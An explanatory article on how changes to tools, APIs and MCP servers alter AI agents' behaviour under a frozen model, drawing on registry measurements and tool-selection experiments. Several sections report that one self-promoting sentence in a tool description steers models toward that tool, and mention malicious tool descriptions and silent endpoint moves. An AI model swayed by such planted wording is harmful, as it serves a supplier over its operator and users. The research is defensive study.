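# How changes in tools, APIs and web pages alter the behavior of AI agents

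## What can change around an agent whose model stays the same?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out with a tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops. The tools are ordinary software that can look up an order, search the web or send money. They use services, data feeds and web pages that other people maintain. All of these are the agent's dependencies, meaning anything it relies on that can change separately from its model. Their owners update them, withdraw them and change what they return on their own schedules.

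A locked model's weights (the numbers set during training) do not change after release, but an agent's dependencies, such as tools, APIs and web pages, still can. Dependency drift is the change in these dependencies over time while the model stays the same, and it can make the agent behave quite differently.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* describe the loop in nearly the same way. A developer's program sends the model a request with instructions, the user's message and a set of tool definitions. Each definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments, their types and their allowed values. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The program runs the operation, since the model cannot run anything itself, and then sends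 the model a new request that contains everything so far plus the result. The model then either calls another tool or gives its final answer.

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop instructs the agent to refund returned goods in full and to pass any refund above €200 to staff. The agent has two tools. `get_order` takes an order number and returns the amount paid and the seller's return terms from an order system run by an outside company. `issue_refund` belongs to a payment company and takes an order number and an amount in euros. When a customer sends back a kettle, the model calls `get_order`, reads `"amount": 45.00` in the result, calls `issue_refund` with 45.00 and tells the customer that the money is on its way.

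Both the definitions and the results reach the model as text. OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the model's input, and bills for them as input. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template, which begins with a sentence announcing that tools are available, followed by the definitions and then the developer's own instructions. A result typically comes back as a string, which the model has to interpret. The tool's code never enters the model's input. So if the order company rewrites a description, or returns a different number for the same kettle, the model receives a different input, just as it would if the customer asked a different question.

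### Behavior as a probability distribution

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent given the same task twice may take different steps. One run therefore says little about how an agent behaves. Its behavior is better described as a probability distribution over trajectories, a trajectory being the full sequence of actions and results in one run. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), a paper on malicious tool descriptions, writes each action as a random draw from a policy that depends on the model's weights, the agent's record of the run so far and the tool descriptions in view. Multiplying these draws by the probabilities of the environment's replies gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ:

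$$P(\tau \mid \theta, c, q, D, E) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c, q, D, h_{t-1}) \cdot E(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *c* for the developer's instructions, *q* for the user's request, *D* for the tool definitions and *E* for the environment. At step *t*, the agent takes action *a<sub>t</sub>* and gets result *y<sub>t</sub>*, which is empty when the action is the final answer. The history *h<sub>t−1</sub>* contains the actions and results before step *t*.

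Locking the model fixes only θ in this expression. A change in *D* affects the first factor at every step, even when the agent does not use the altered tool, because the prompt contains all the tool definitions each time the model makes a choice. A change in *E* affects the second factor, and then all later choices through the history.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the refund agent issues the refund in 98 runs out of 100 when it reads 45.00, and passes the case to staff in 95 out of 100 when it reads 4500. These rates depend on the model and its instructions, so they stay the same when the order company starts to report amounts in cents. But the agent now reads 4500 for the kettle, so it usually passes the case to staff, and a customer who would have had the money the same day has to wait for a person to look at it.

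A model's weights can suit one wording of a tool definition better than another. Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common tools, such as a command line and a text editor, and has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. A supplier who changes a tool's wording may therefore move the agent away from what it was trained on.

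Researchers who need a precise definition of an agent include its tools in that definition. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) proposes a statistical correction that requires rerunning an agent many times on parts of a dataset. The paper defines the agent as a random mapping from data to a chosen analysis, and the exact model, tools and runtime configuration are fixed parts of that mapping. The only remaining randomness comes from the model's sampling and from tool outputs that vary on their own, for instance with a random seed. Under this definition, an agent with an updated tool is a different agent, and measurements of the old agent do not automatically apply to it.

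### How tool definitions reach the agent

Many programs fetch their tool definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, instead of storing them. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The agent's program, as the client, requests a list of them at run time, puts the definitions into the model's input and forwards the model's calls. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, the list may change over time. The July 2026 revision abolished protocol-level sessions, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) records in its changelog, and a server may no longer give different lists to different connections. It may still replace the list while an agent is halfway through a task. Each list now comes with a lifetime for which the client can keep a copy, but the proposal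 that introduced it, Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, describes the lifetime as an estimate, and a server can change its tools sooner. Clients can subscribe to notices of changes, but some servers don't offer them. These changes take little code. In an example from the documentation of the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript kit, one line on a running server rewrites a tool's description to "Run the weekly report and email it", and the next line switches the tool off.

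An MCP server usually relies on another service. Mastouri and colleagues, cited in *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026), analyzed 116 official MCP servers and found that 88.6% relied wholly or partly on REST APIs, the common kind of web interface through which programs call a service. About 92% of the tools were simple wrappers that pass the call to the service and return its answer. The service behind such a wrapper can change while the tool definition stays exactly the same.

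### Six kinds of change

An operator who saved the tool definitions on the day of testing can compare them with today's. The type of change determines whether this comparison helps and how likely an error is to reveal the change. The table shows six changes, each applied separately to the invented refund agent.

| What moves | Change in the refund example | Does an old-style call raise an error? | Does a comparison of schemas show it? |
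|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | The order company withdraws `get_order` | Yes | Yes |
| Structure of the schema | `get_order` now requires a second argument, `region` | Yes | Yes |
| Wording of the description | The description of `issue_refund` gains the words "preferred remedy for any complaint" | No | Only if it includes the descriptions |
| Meaning of a value | `get_order` reports `amount` in cents instead of euros | No | No, unless the supplier also edits the description |
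| Returned content | The seller's terms in the result of `get_order` allow 14 days for returns instead of 30 | No | No |
| Side effects | `issue_refund` pays at once; before, it queued the payment for staff to approve | No | No, unless the supplier also edits the description |

The first two rows each list an error and a visible difference, but both have exceptions. A call to a withdrawn tool fails only if the program still offers that tool to the model. Once the program has fetched the new list, `get_order` is missing from the input, so the model can't call it and might take the amount from the customer's own message instead. During a temporary outage, by contrast, the call fails even though the tool's definition has not changed.

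The Model Context Protocol also distinguishes protocol errors from execution errors. Calling an unknown tool produces a protocol error, which the client may pass on to the model. A missing or invalid argument produces an execution error, which the client should pass on so that the model can correct the call and retry. An agent that omits the new `region` argument may therefore recover by itself, though it may have to guess the region.

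Changes to the structure of a result are harder to catch than changes to the arguments, because the protocol makes a description of the output optional. If `get_order` has no such description and the supplier renames `amount` to `total`, the call still succeeds and a comparison of definitions finds no difference. In *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar hypothetical case, which they propose for a future benchmark and did not run. A reimbursement agent calls a service that used to return a retention period of 30 days under one key and now returns the word "strict" under another. For one user, the agent stops when it finds the old key missing. For a second user, it has stored a routine built on that key, and its attempts at repair put invalid data into report tables and carry the obsolete retention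 rule into later compliance checks.

Wording matters because the model has little other information when it picks a tool. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". This is a vendor's advice, given without figures, but it fits the mechanism, because the description is part of *D* and every choice depends on *D*. After the edit in the table, the refund agent might refund customers who had only asked for a replacement lid. Comparing only argument names and types would miss the edit, while comparing the complete text would catch it but also flag trivial changes such as punctuation fixes.

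The meaning of a value can also change while the tool's complete text stays the same. In the refund example, if amounts switch from euros to cents, any order above €2.00 appears as a number above 200, so the agent sends almost every refund to staff. An order of €1.80 appears as 180, which is under the limit, and the agent pays the customer €180. Validating against the schema does not catch the change because 45.00 and 4500 are both valid numbers. Suppliers commonly state units only in the description, if at all. The weather tool in the Model Context Protocol specification returns a temperature of type "number" and mentions Celsius only in the accompanying text. Anthropic's example of a well-described tool, which looks up stock prices, gives the currency in the same way. In a more robust example from OpenAI, the result includes the unit next to the number, so a supplier who switched units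 would have to change a visible field or return a false one.

Unlike a change in meaning, a change in content gives the agent a new result that is correct as it stands. If the seller now accepts returns for only 14 days, an agent that turns away a customer on day 20 is acting correctly. So a shift in behavior after a change doesn't prove there is a fault, and somebody has to decide whether the shift was wanted.

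The side effects row is unusual because the agent's trajectory may not change. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark of agents in simulated business software, models an agent's situation as partially observable, meaning that the agent receives observations such as tool output but never the full state of the world. Both before and after the update, `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount and returns a confirmation. A log of the run would look identical, but the money now leaves the account without anyone's approval. Under the protocol, suppliers can annotate a tool's behavior, but clients must distrust the annotations unless the server itself is trusted. Dunkel proposes labelling each tool as read, write, admin or dangerous, but concedes that the label is a declaration by its author and that the format does not enforce it.

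In four of the six rows, old-style calls still work and produce no error, and agents tend to carry on through these silent changes. Errors are an unreliable signal even when nobody has updated anything. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) classifies 833 discussion threads about confirmed faults from 473 actively maintained server projects. It describes servers that stay up but return wrong content, leave something out or answer too late. One example is a setting that the server accepts but does not enforce, so that a default applies without notice. These faults are defects rather than deliberate updates, but the model cannot tell the two apart from the result alone.

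### What does not count as dependency drift

Two other changes can produce the same symptoms. First, a developer may move the refund agent to a newer model, which has a different θ and may well respond to the old inputs in a new way. Second, the company that makes the model can cause dependency drift without changing the weights. For example, Anthropic runs the web search and web fetch tools that it offers with Claude, so a locked Claude model that searches the web still depends on a service that Anthropic can alter.

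The other is a change in what users ask for. Suppose one refund request in ten concerns an order above €200, and after Christmas the share rises to one in four. The agent will pass two and a half times as many cases to staff, although it responds to any given request as it did in November. In the notation above, the mix of requests *q* has changed while θ, *D* and *E* have not. Qian and colleagues also list the evolution of tools and drift in the user's context as separate dimensions of change. They add the agent's own memories and learned skills, which can also change under a frozen model. These are part of the agent, not its dependencies, but they affect how much harm a given update does, as with the two users of the reimbursement agent.

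## How often do tools, APIs and web services change?

Much of the evidence on how often agents' tools change comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because its official registry is public and keeps every published version of an entry. An entry is a short record that helps others find a developer's MCP server. It gives a name, a version number, a description and either a software package to install or the web address (endpoint) of a server that runs elsewhere. The registry covers a small part of existing MCP servers. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a November 2026 census that also drew on package collections, configuration files on GitHub and lists of web hostnames, counted about 505,000 remote servers and packages, more than twenty times what the registry held in August.

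### Changes to registry entries

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the whole registry in August 2026. The registry held 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Most servers had only one version. For the 8,900 servers with several, the paper compared the description, packages and remote endpoints of each version with those of the next.

Of these 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed at least one of the three fields. A package or endpoint was added by 21.0% and withdrawn by 15.7%. In 40.6%, the description or destination changed while all the identifiers stayed the same, and 4.2% (370 servers) moved their endpoint to a different host. Across the whole registry, only 21% of servers had any recorded change and 1.7% moved to a different host.

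Kraishan calls the changes under stable identifiers "silent", but an agent's old calls may still work after them. Most of these changes are rewritten server descriptions, which help people and programs find a server and are limited to 100 characters by the registry. Once an agent connects, its model reads separate descriptions of the individual tools. The registry has no field for these, so they appear in none of the 72,606 records. The census therefore can't measure how often the tools themselves change. A developer could rewrite every tool on a server without the change appearing in the census, or reword the server's description and leave the tools alone.

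A moved endpoint matters more to an agent because a client that looks up the server by name now reaches a different machine, without any notice through the protocol. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A few servers publish new versions very often (one had 1,159), but limiting each server to 20 comparisons barely changed the estimate.

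Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. This conclusion seems too strong because it holds only for users who install a server on the day it appears. Many early edits may also be developers correcting a new entry.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that servers' registry entries change less often as they age. Among 5,594 servers followed from their arrival, there were 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week and 6.9 in the tenth. Bharti used 120 snapshots of the same registry, taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026, and counted a change in any field of an entry. Three quarters of the servers never changed in that time. Of the servers listed on a given day, 11.9% changed within 30 days,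 and only 3.3% changed their description.

These figures are lower than the daily rate suggests. On a median day, 1.47% of entries changed. If every server were equally likely to change each day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

$$1-(1-0.01465)^{30}\approx 0.36$$

or about three times what Bharti measured. The calculation fails because the same servers change again and again: 15,805 changes came from only 4,652 servers, and the busiest 5% of servers made 61% of all changes. An operator therefore learns more from a server's own history than from the average. Of the servers that changed in the first half of the period, 31.2% changed again in the second half, compared with 4.4% of those that had been stable. However, this comparison covers only the 3,492 servers present from the start, and about half of the servers that changed in Bharti's later test periods were new arrivals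 with no history to go on.

### Changes to the tools themselves

Seeing how tool definitions have changed requires running old versions of the servers that provide them. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took server names from GitHub and two other platforms and found 1,461 of them on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages that keeps past releases. They kept the 515 servers they could deploy, which had 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated 22.1%. The paper's introduction describes the combined 54.6% as "deleted or replaced", which overstates the change because most of those tools were modified.

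The time between first and latest version differs from server to server, so these figures are shares of tools, not monthly rates. The sample also leaves out servers that no longer run, which can be a large group. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 npm servers at random from the registry and could run only 195. The others did not necessarily fail because of an update, since a server may also fail to start because it lacks an access key.

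The most common changes in Liu and colleagues' data were a new tool description, a new tool, a new argument description and a new optional argument. None of these would normally break a call written for the previous version, so the typical update raises no error. Toolsets also tend to grow. The average number of tools, the number of arguments and the length of descriptions all rose from version to version. Bharti found 248 increases and 17 decreases in the tool counts stated in servers' registry descriptions.

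The number of changes can overstate or understate the harm to agents. If the payment company in the refund example adds an optional `note` argument to `issue_refund`, Liu and colleagues would count a modified tool, but the refund agent may well work as before. They would miss an unannounced switch from euros to cents, which disrupts almost every refund. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on agents in a separate experiment.

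Repeating the same call and comparing the responses comes closer to what an agent encounters. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers, then probed them eleven times over eleven weeks. They kept each server's version fixed and ignored fields that vary anyway, such as timestamps. Seven tools departed from their recorded responses. Three of them did so after the same version was reinstalled, possibly because installing a package can also fetch newer versions of its dependencies.

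Seven tools are too few to estimate a general rate of change, and a changed response may contain newer, correct information. The method also misses side effects that don't appear in responses. But it shows that a tool's responses can change while its version number stays the same, which registry data could not have revealed.

### Servers that stop working

Liu and colleagues also tested 1,869 remote endpoints, found through the MCP hosting platform Smithery, once a week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in week 1 to 52.0% in week 12, which left 48.0% not working. The paper's introduction reports "20.7% of remote servers unavailable", but that figure is the drop in percentage points.

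At most 71.5% of the servers that worked in week 1 still worked in week 12, and the true share is lower if some servers that were down in week 1 had recovered by then. The tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark use 3.76 servers on average. If an agent relied on four servers and they failed independently, the chance that all four still worked in week 12 would be at most 26%.

Most developers would probably choose better servers than these. The typical MCP server is obscure; Kraishan found that the median one in the registry has a single star on GitHub, and 7,156 have none. Liu and colleagues expect servers that need an access key to change more often, since companies tend to maintain them. Company maintenance may also make a server less likely to disappear.

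It is also unclear how many of the failures came from updates. The main errors were "Bad Request" (18.9%) and "Internal Server Error" (16.7%), and Liu and colleagues attribute both to incompatibilities that arose as the servers changed. The error codes alone do not prove this, and 27.3% of the endpoints already failed in the first week, before the study could have observed any change.

A registry listing does not show that a server works, because an entry can remain after the service has shut down. In Bharti's data, only 133 servers had disappeared from the registry by the end of the period, and most of those that disappeared temporarily came back unchanged. Few servers disappear partly because Model Context Protocol does not currently let developers delete a published server.

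Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) also found many neglected projects in an earlier study, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. They collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces over 14 days. After removing placeholders, inactive copies and other unusable records, they analyzed 8,401 projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients). Developers had updated 40.9% of the servers within the previous 90 days, while 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year.

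The last figure is odd because a server with no activity for over a year would be older than the protocol, which Anthropic introduced less than a year before the paper appeared in September 2025. Some marketplaces may have listed older repositories that were never MCP servers. Updating a repository also doesn't necessarily change a tool, and a server can return different results without being updated, since most servers pass calls on to another service.

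The problem is older than MCP. ToolBench, a benchmark with 3,451 tools, tested agents on live web APIs, and Liu and colleagues report that such tests gave unstable results because endpoints kept changing and providers withdrew services. StableToolBench (2024) replaced the live services with a virtual server. Chen and colleagues, who built on it, explain that this server stores earlier responses and returns the same output whenever it receives the same arguments. That makes scores comparable, but agents no longer encounter the changes they would encounter in real use.

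### How much notice developers get

The Model Context Protocol itself also changes. In March 2025, its maintainers added a way to bundle several messages into one, and in June they removed it without a deprecation period. In July 2026, they adopted a policy that requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The period starts with the release of the revision that first marks the feature as deprecated. The proposal to deprecate a feature must explain how to migrate or state that no migration is needed, and any replacement it names must already be part of the specification. If a feature poses an active security risk that nobody can fix in place, the maintainers can shorten the period to ninety days.

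The policy sets a minimum period, and a feature may stay deprecated for much longer. The table lists the main features that are now deprecated, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026).

| Feature | Deprecated since | Earliest removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots (the client tells the server which directories to use) | July 2026 | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 | Directories or files given as tool arguments |
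| Sampling (the server asks the client's model for text) | July 2026 | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 | Direct calls to a model provider |
| Logging through the protocol | July 2026 | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 | Ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, a monitoring standard |
| Dynamic Client Registration (a way for clients to register for access) | July 2026 | First revision on or after 28 July 2027 | Client ID Metadata Documents |
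| HTTP+SSE (an older way to carry messages between client and server) | March 2025 | Three months after the policy became final | Streamable HTTP |

The official list gives HTTP+SSE three months, while the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) gives it "a year-long offramp". Developers who still depend on it would be wise to plan for the shorter period. Guo and colleagues found SSE in 194 of the 341 clients they examined in 2025. It has become rare among servers, and Kraishan counted 308 that still declared it among the 14,353 whose code was available to scan.

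The July revision also removed some features outright, including the opening handshake between client and server. Software can keep working after such a removal because both sides may support several versions of the protocol at once. Under the current Model Context Protocol rules, every request includes its protocol version, and a server that doesn't support that version returns an error listing the versions it supports. So when a protocol update breaks a connection, the client usually gets an error that identifies the cause.

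The main official programming libraries for Model Context Protocol must mark deprecated features and should warn developers whose programs use them. But a developer who writes a client without these libraries and doesn't read the list of changes gets no warning. The project acknowledges this as an open problem.

The twelve-month rule covers the protocol, not the servers that use it. Model Context Protocol requires developers to give each server entry they publish a unique version number, and they can't change the entry afterward. It recommends semantic versioning, in which the first number rises when an update breaks existing uses, but accepts other formats. These rules apply only to the entry, so the operator of a remote server can still replace the program behind its address without publishing anything.

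Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, measured how developers use these options in a copy of the registry with 20,359 servers. Almost all version numbers (96.9%) followed the recommended format, so developers seem willing to follow guidance where it exists. Only about 1.5% of servers ever used the registry's deprecation status. That status applies to a whole server, not to a single tool, and it allows a free-text note but has no field for an end date or a successor. Of 369 repositories for companies' own MCP servers, one mentioned a planned shutdown in its introductory file. No rule requires notice when a developer rewords a tool description, the kind of change that Liu and colleagues found most often in npm packages.

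People disagree about whether agents need such notice. Nathan Booker, whose question prompted Lane's count, suggested that suppliers could change agent-facing tools faster than ordinary APIs, because a model can reason about a change much as a person adapts to a redesigned screen. Lane accepts this for a renamed field but expects agents to do worse than people when a meaning, price or usage limit changes. A person who sees an unexpected charge complains, while an agent may retry or quietly stop producing a result that others depend on. Lane also points out that the protocol's own maintainers chose to give twelve months' notice rather than rely on models to adapt. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because protocol features mostly concern ordinary client software, which cannot reason about a change, whereas a model rereads the tool definitions on every run.

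## How much does a tool's wording decide whether an agent uses it?

Suppose the online shop connects its refund agent to a second payment company. The agent now has `issue_refund` and `send_refund`, which take the same arguments and do the same job. The model's only information about the tools comes from their definitions, so it can't determine which company pays faster or fails less often unless someone has included that there.

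A model chooses a tool by writing its name. At that point in its output, it gives every possible next piece of text a probability that depends on the whole input. The request usually determines the choice, since a refund calls for a payment tool rather than a search engine. But when two tools fit the request equally well, any other difference between them can decide which one the model picks, such as a confident phrase, a familiar name or a higher place in the list.

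### One extra sentence

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far wording alone can shift an agent's choice of tool. The first version, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, came out in May 2025 and covered ten models. The conference version of November 2025 covers 17. The experiments use 258 queries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, each with one suitable tool. For each query, the researchers added a second tool with the same interface and an edited description. They ran every query twice, with the edited tool listed first in one run and second in the other, which gave 516 test cases.

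Their measure is the correct usage rate. A case counts for a tool if the model calls that tool at least once with correct arguments and never calls it with incorrect ones:

$$\text{correct usage rate of a tool} = \frac{\text{cases that count for the tool}}{\text{all cases}}$$

The two tools' rates need not add up to 100%. A case counts for both tools if the model calls both correctly, and for neither if it gets the arguments wrong or calls no tool.

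The most effective single edit was one added sentence, which claimed that the tool was the most effective for the purpose and asked the model to call it whenever possible. With this sentence, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. These rates correspond to 404 and 54 cases out of 516, so the ratio between them is

$$\frac{404/516}{54/516} = \frac{404}{54} \approx 7.48$$

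For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, the counts were about 345 and 44, which gives a ratio of 7.84.

These ratios compare two tools in the same test, so they don't show how much the added sentence changed each tool's use. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools, it used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, a ratio of 5.9 to 1 from position alone. Averaged over both positions, the rate for an unedited tool was 46.9%. Adding the sentence raised the edited tool's rate by about two thirds, to 78.3%. The original tool's rate fell by more than three quarters, to 10.5%, although its description was unchanged.

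The sentence also had a larger effect than the tool's position. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in at least 146 of the 258 cases where it came second (56.6%), compared with 13.6% for an unedited tool in second place. This minimum assumes that GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in all 258 cases where it came first.

Other edits, including claims that the tool was actively maintained, mentions of well-known companies, numerical claims and longer descriptions, changed how often GPT-4.1 used the tool but had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B. An operator who tests a new description on one model therefore learns little about how another model will respond to it. The poster by Faghih and colleagues on the 17 models reports that claims of maintenance worked especially well on proprietary models, and that larger models and reasoning models were also susceptible. Combining several edits had the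 strongest effect and led both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original.

*BiasBusters* (2025) found similar preferences when it gave seven models sets of tools that did the same job but came from different providers. The models either fixated on one provider or favored tools that appeared earlier in the input. A model with such a preference may keep choosing a slow or unreliable service. Where providers charge for each request, the preference also determines which of them earn money.

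Because a tool's position in the list affects whether an agent uses it, an update can change the agent's behavior without changing any definition. The model receives a different input if a server returns the same tools in a different order or puts a new tool at the top of the list. An operator who compares the definitions one by one would find no change to the existing tools.

Faghih and colleagues suggest that agents should choose tools based on records of past use, either their own or a wider community's. This would make it harder for a supplier to get a tool used more by boasting in its description. The records would help less after an update, since they would describe the earlier version.

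### Names the model expects

A tool's name also matters because the model has to reproduce it exactly for the call to work. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song et al., 2025) studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which often call a plausible tool that doesn't exist instead of one they have. For example, a refund agent with a small model might call `get_order_details` because that function name is common, when its tool is actually named `get_order`.

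The researchers suspected that small models fall back on naming habits from their original training. Their method, PA-Tool, therefore changes the names to suit the model. It shows the model a tool's description and asks for a suitable name 32 times. It then gives each suggestion *s<sub>i</sub>* a score, which is the number of other suggestions that resemble it:

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[\, d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max} \right]$$

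Here *d* is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other, and *ℓ*<sub>max</sub> is the length of the longest suggestion. If the longest suggestion has 20 characters, two names count as similar when they are at most four edits apart. The suggestion with the highest score replaces the original name. A high score means the model keeps producing nearly the same name, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the name is familiar from training.

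All four small models chose the right tool more often with the new names on RoTBench, a benchmark with 568 tools and 105 test cases. The gains ranged from 5.7 to 10.5 percentage points. The largest, from 58.1% to 68.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, amounts to 11 more correct cases. Errors in which a model invented a tool name fell by 80%.

RoTBench also has four levels of noise that distort tool and argument names, for instance by spelling them backwards. These gains are from the version without noise, so even ordinary names make small models somewhat less accurate.

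Tool names that are clearer to people don't always help models. Two annotators with software engineering backgrounds renamed the tools in MetaTool, another benchmark, to make them more intuitive. Qwen2.5-3B's score for telling similar tools apart rose from 48.7% to 54.6%, but Llama 3.2 3B's score on tasks that need several tools fell from 79.1% to 72.6%. PA-Tool's own names also lowered one score, that of Qwen2.5-3B on tasks that need several tools, from 75.1% to 72.6%. A supplier who makes tool names clearer in an update therefore can't assume that every agent will benefit. Lee and colleagues did not rename tools for large commercial models, which had less to gain because the three they tested chose the right tool in 79.1% to 83.3% of the same RoTBench cases with the original names.

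### Training on a fixed set of tools

Developers often train a model further on the tools it will use, which can improve its performance but also make it more dependent on the tools' exact names. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to do this with Qwen2.5-7B and 12 tools that look up places in Beijing, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples of successful runs. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the tasks itself and receives a reward, in this study mostly for a correct final answer.

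The researchers then changed one tool at a time and gave the models 880 test tasks. The training data contained none of these changes. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, averaged over three tools.

| Change to one tool | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| New name with the same meaning | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Extra word or digit in the name | 76.7% | 90.6% |
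| Random name, such as `Tool_a2fb` | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Old name with a different description, while a new tool takes over the job | 49.8% | 68.7% |

Many of the test tasks never need the changed tool, so the loss on tasks that do need it is larger than the loss shown in the table.

The fine-tuned model sometimes kept using a tool name that no longer existed. In one run, the input listed `search_for_map_coordinates`, but the model called `search_map_coordinates`, the tool's name during training, and got an error. It then made up coordinates for the place and sent them to the distance tool. In Lv and colleagues' example of the same change, the model trained by reinforcement learning used the new name.

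A small change to a tool's name can reduce accuracy more than a large one. Renaming `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 82.3% to 78.5%. Renaming it to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered accuracy to 66.9% and raised the share of invalid calls from about 0.5% to 17.3%. One possible reason is that the model reverts to the old name more easily when the new one is so similar, but the study did not test this.

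Among the changes in the table, both models did worst when a familiar tool name had a new description. For example, the old distance tool now returned only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, and a tool with a new name calculated distances. For the adult ticket tool, 23.4% of the fine-tuned model's calls still went to the old tool, compared with 4.8% after reinforcement learning and 1.6% for the original model, before either kind of training. So most of the habit of calling the old tool seems to come from fine-tuning.

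But calls to the old tool can't explain the whole loss. After reinforcement learning, just 0.1% of the model's calls went to the old coordinate tool, yet its accuracy in that test was only 73.5%. It also made fewer tool calls per task than usual, so it may sometimes have skipped the step instead of switching to the new tool.

Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to what each rewards. Fine-tuning rewards the model for copying the text of its examples, including the tool names, and the examples contain only successful calls. In reinforcement learning, a wrong call returns an error and the model may lose its reward, which encourages it to take the descriptions and results into account.

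However, their remedy suggests that the examples matter at least as much as the method. They replaced 30% of the fine-tuning data with altered runs, with renamed tools, rewritten descriptions and errors. In the test with a familiar name and a new description, the fine-tuned model had lost 50.4% of its normal accuracy on the adult ticket tool, but it lost only 4.1% with the altered data. Changing only the names and descriptions reduced the loss to 14.9%. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a model that handles new names, as long as the names in its examples vary.

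The paper's detailed results don't support its claim that the fine-tuned model becomes less robust with more training. When a familiar tool name had a new description, the model's average accuracy rose from 34.7% after 200 training steps to 49.8% after 800, and it also retained a larger share of its normal accuracy. Most of the loss in robustness had apparently happened by the first measurement.

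This study used one fairly small model in a simulated environment. Lv and colleagues repeated part of it with a real driving-distance service and saw the same patterns. Companies that sell large models usually combine both kinds of training and use many more tools, so the size of the effect may be very different for their models.

### Updates without a rival

The high ratios that Faghih and colleagues found apply to an agent that has two nearly identical tools. Most updates change a tool that has no close substitute, so persuasive wording can increase its use much less. If the refund agent already calls `get_order` in 94 out of 100 cases that need it, a better description can add at most six more, while a bad edit can lose most of the 94.

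A persuasive sentence can also make an agent call a tool when it shouldn't. Faghih and colleagues could not have seen this because every query in their test had a suitable tool. MetaTool includes requests that none of the available tools can handle. Llama 3.2 3B identified 43.6% of these requests with the original tool names and 60.6% with the PA-Tool names. If names can have this effect on a small model, an instruction to call a tool whenever possible might well lead to refunds that no customer requested.

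An update can also leave an agent with two tools for the same job, because a supplier who replaces a tool may keep the old one available for a while so that customers can move over. This resembles the test in which Lv and colleagues gave a familiar name a new description and moved its job to a new tool. Even the more robust model lost about a quarter of its accuracy in that test. An agent connected to several suppliers may also have had overlapping tools from the start. If the second payment company in the refund example starts to describe `send_refund` as the best tool for every refund, the agent may largely stop using `issue_refund`. An operator who monitors only the definition of `issue_refund` won't find the cause, because the first company will have changed nothing.

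Some of Lv and colleagues' tests had no rival tool, which makes them closer to an ordinary update. The plain renamings, for example, had a much smaller effect than the ratios between rival tools might suggest. In another test, the ticket tools kept their names and arguments, but the discounted adult price in the description changed from half the original price to a tenth. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 68.9%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning stayed above 92%. In one run, the fine-tuned model received a discounted price of 18.8 and wrote that the original price was 18.8 / 0.1, but gave the answer as 94 instead of 188. Dividing by 0.2, the discount that the child ticket tool had during training, gives exactly 94. So a model can repeat the new rule from an updated description and still apply an old one. This example doesn't show how often such errors change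 the result of a longer task.

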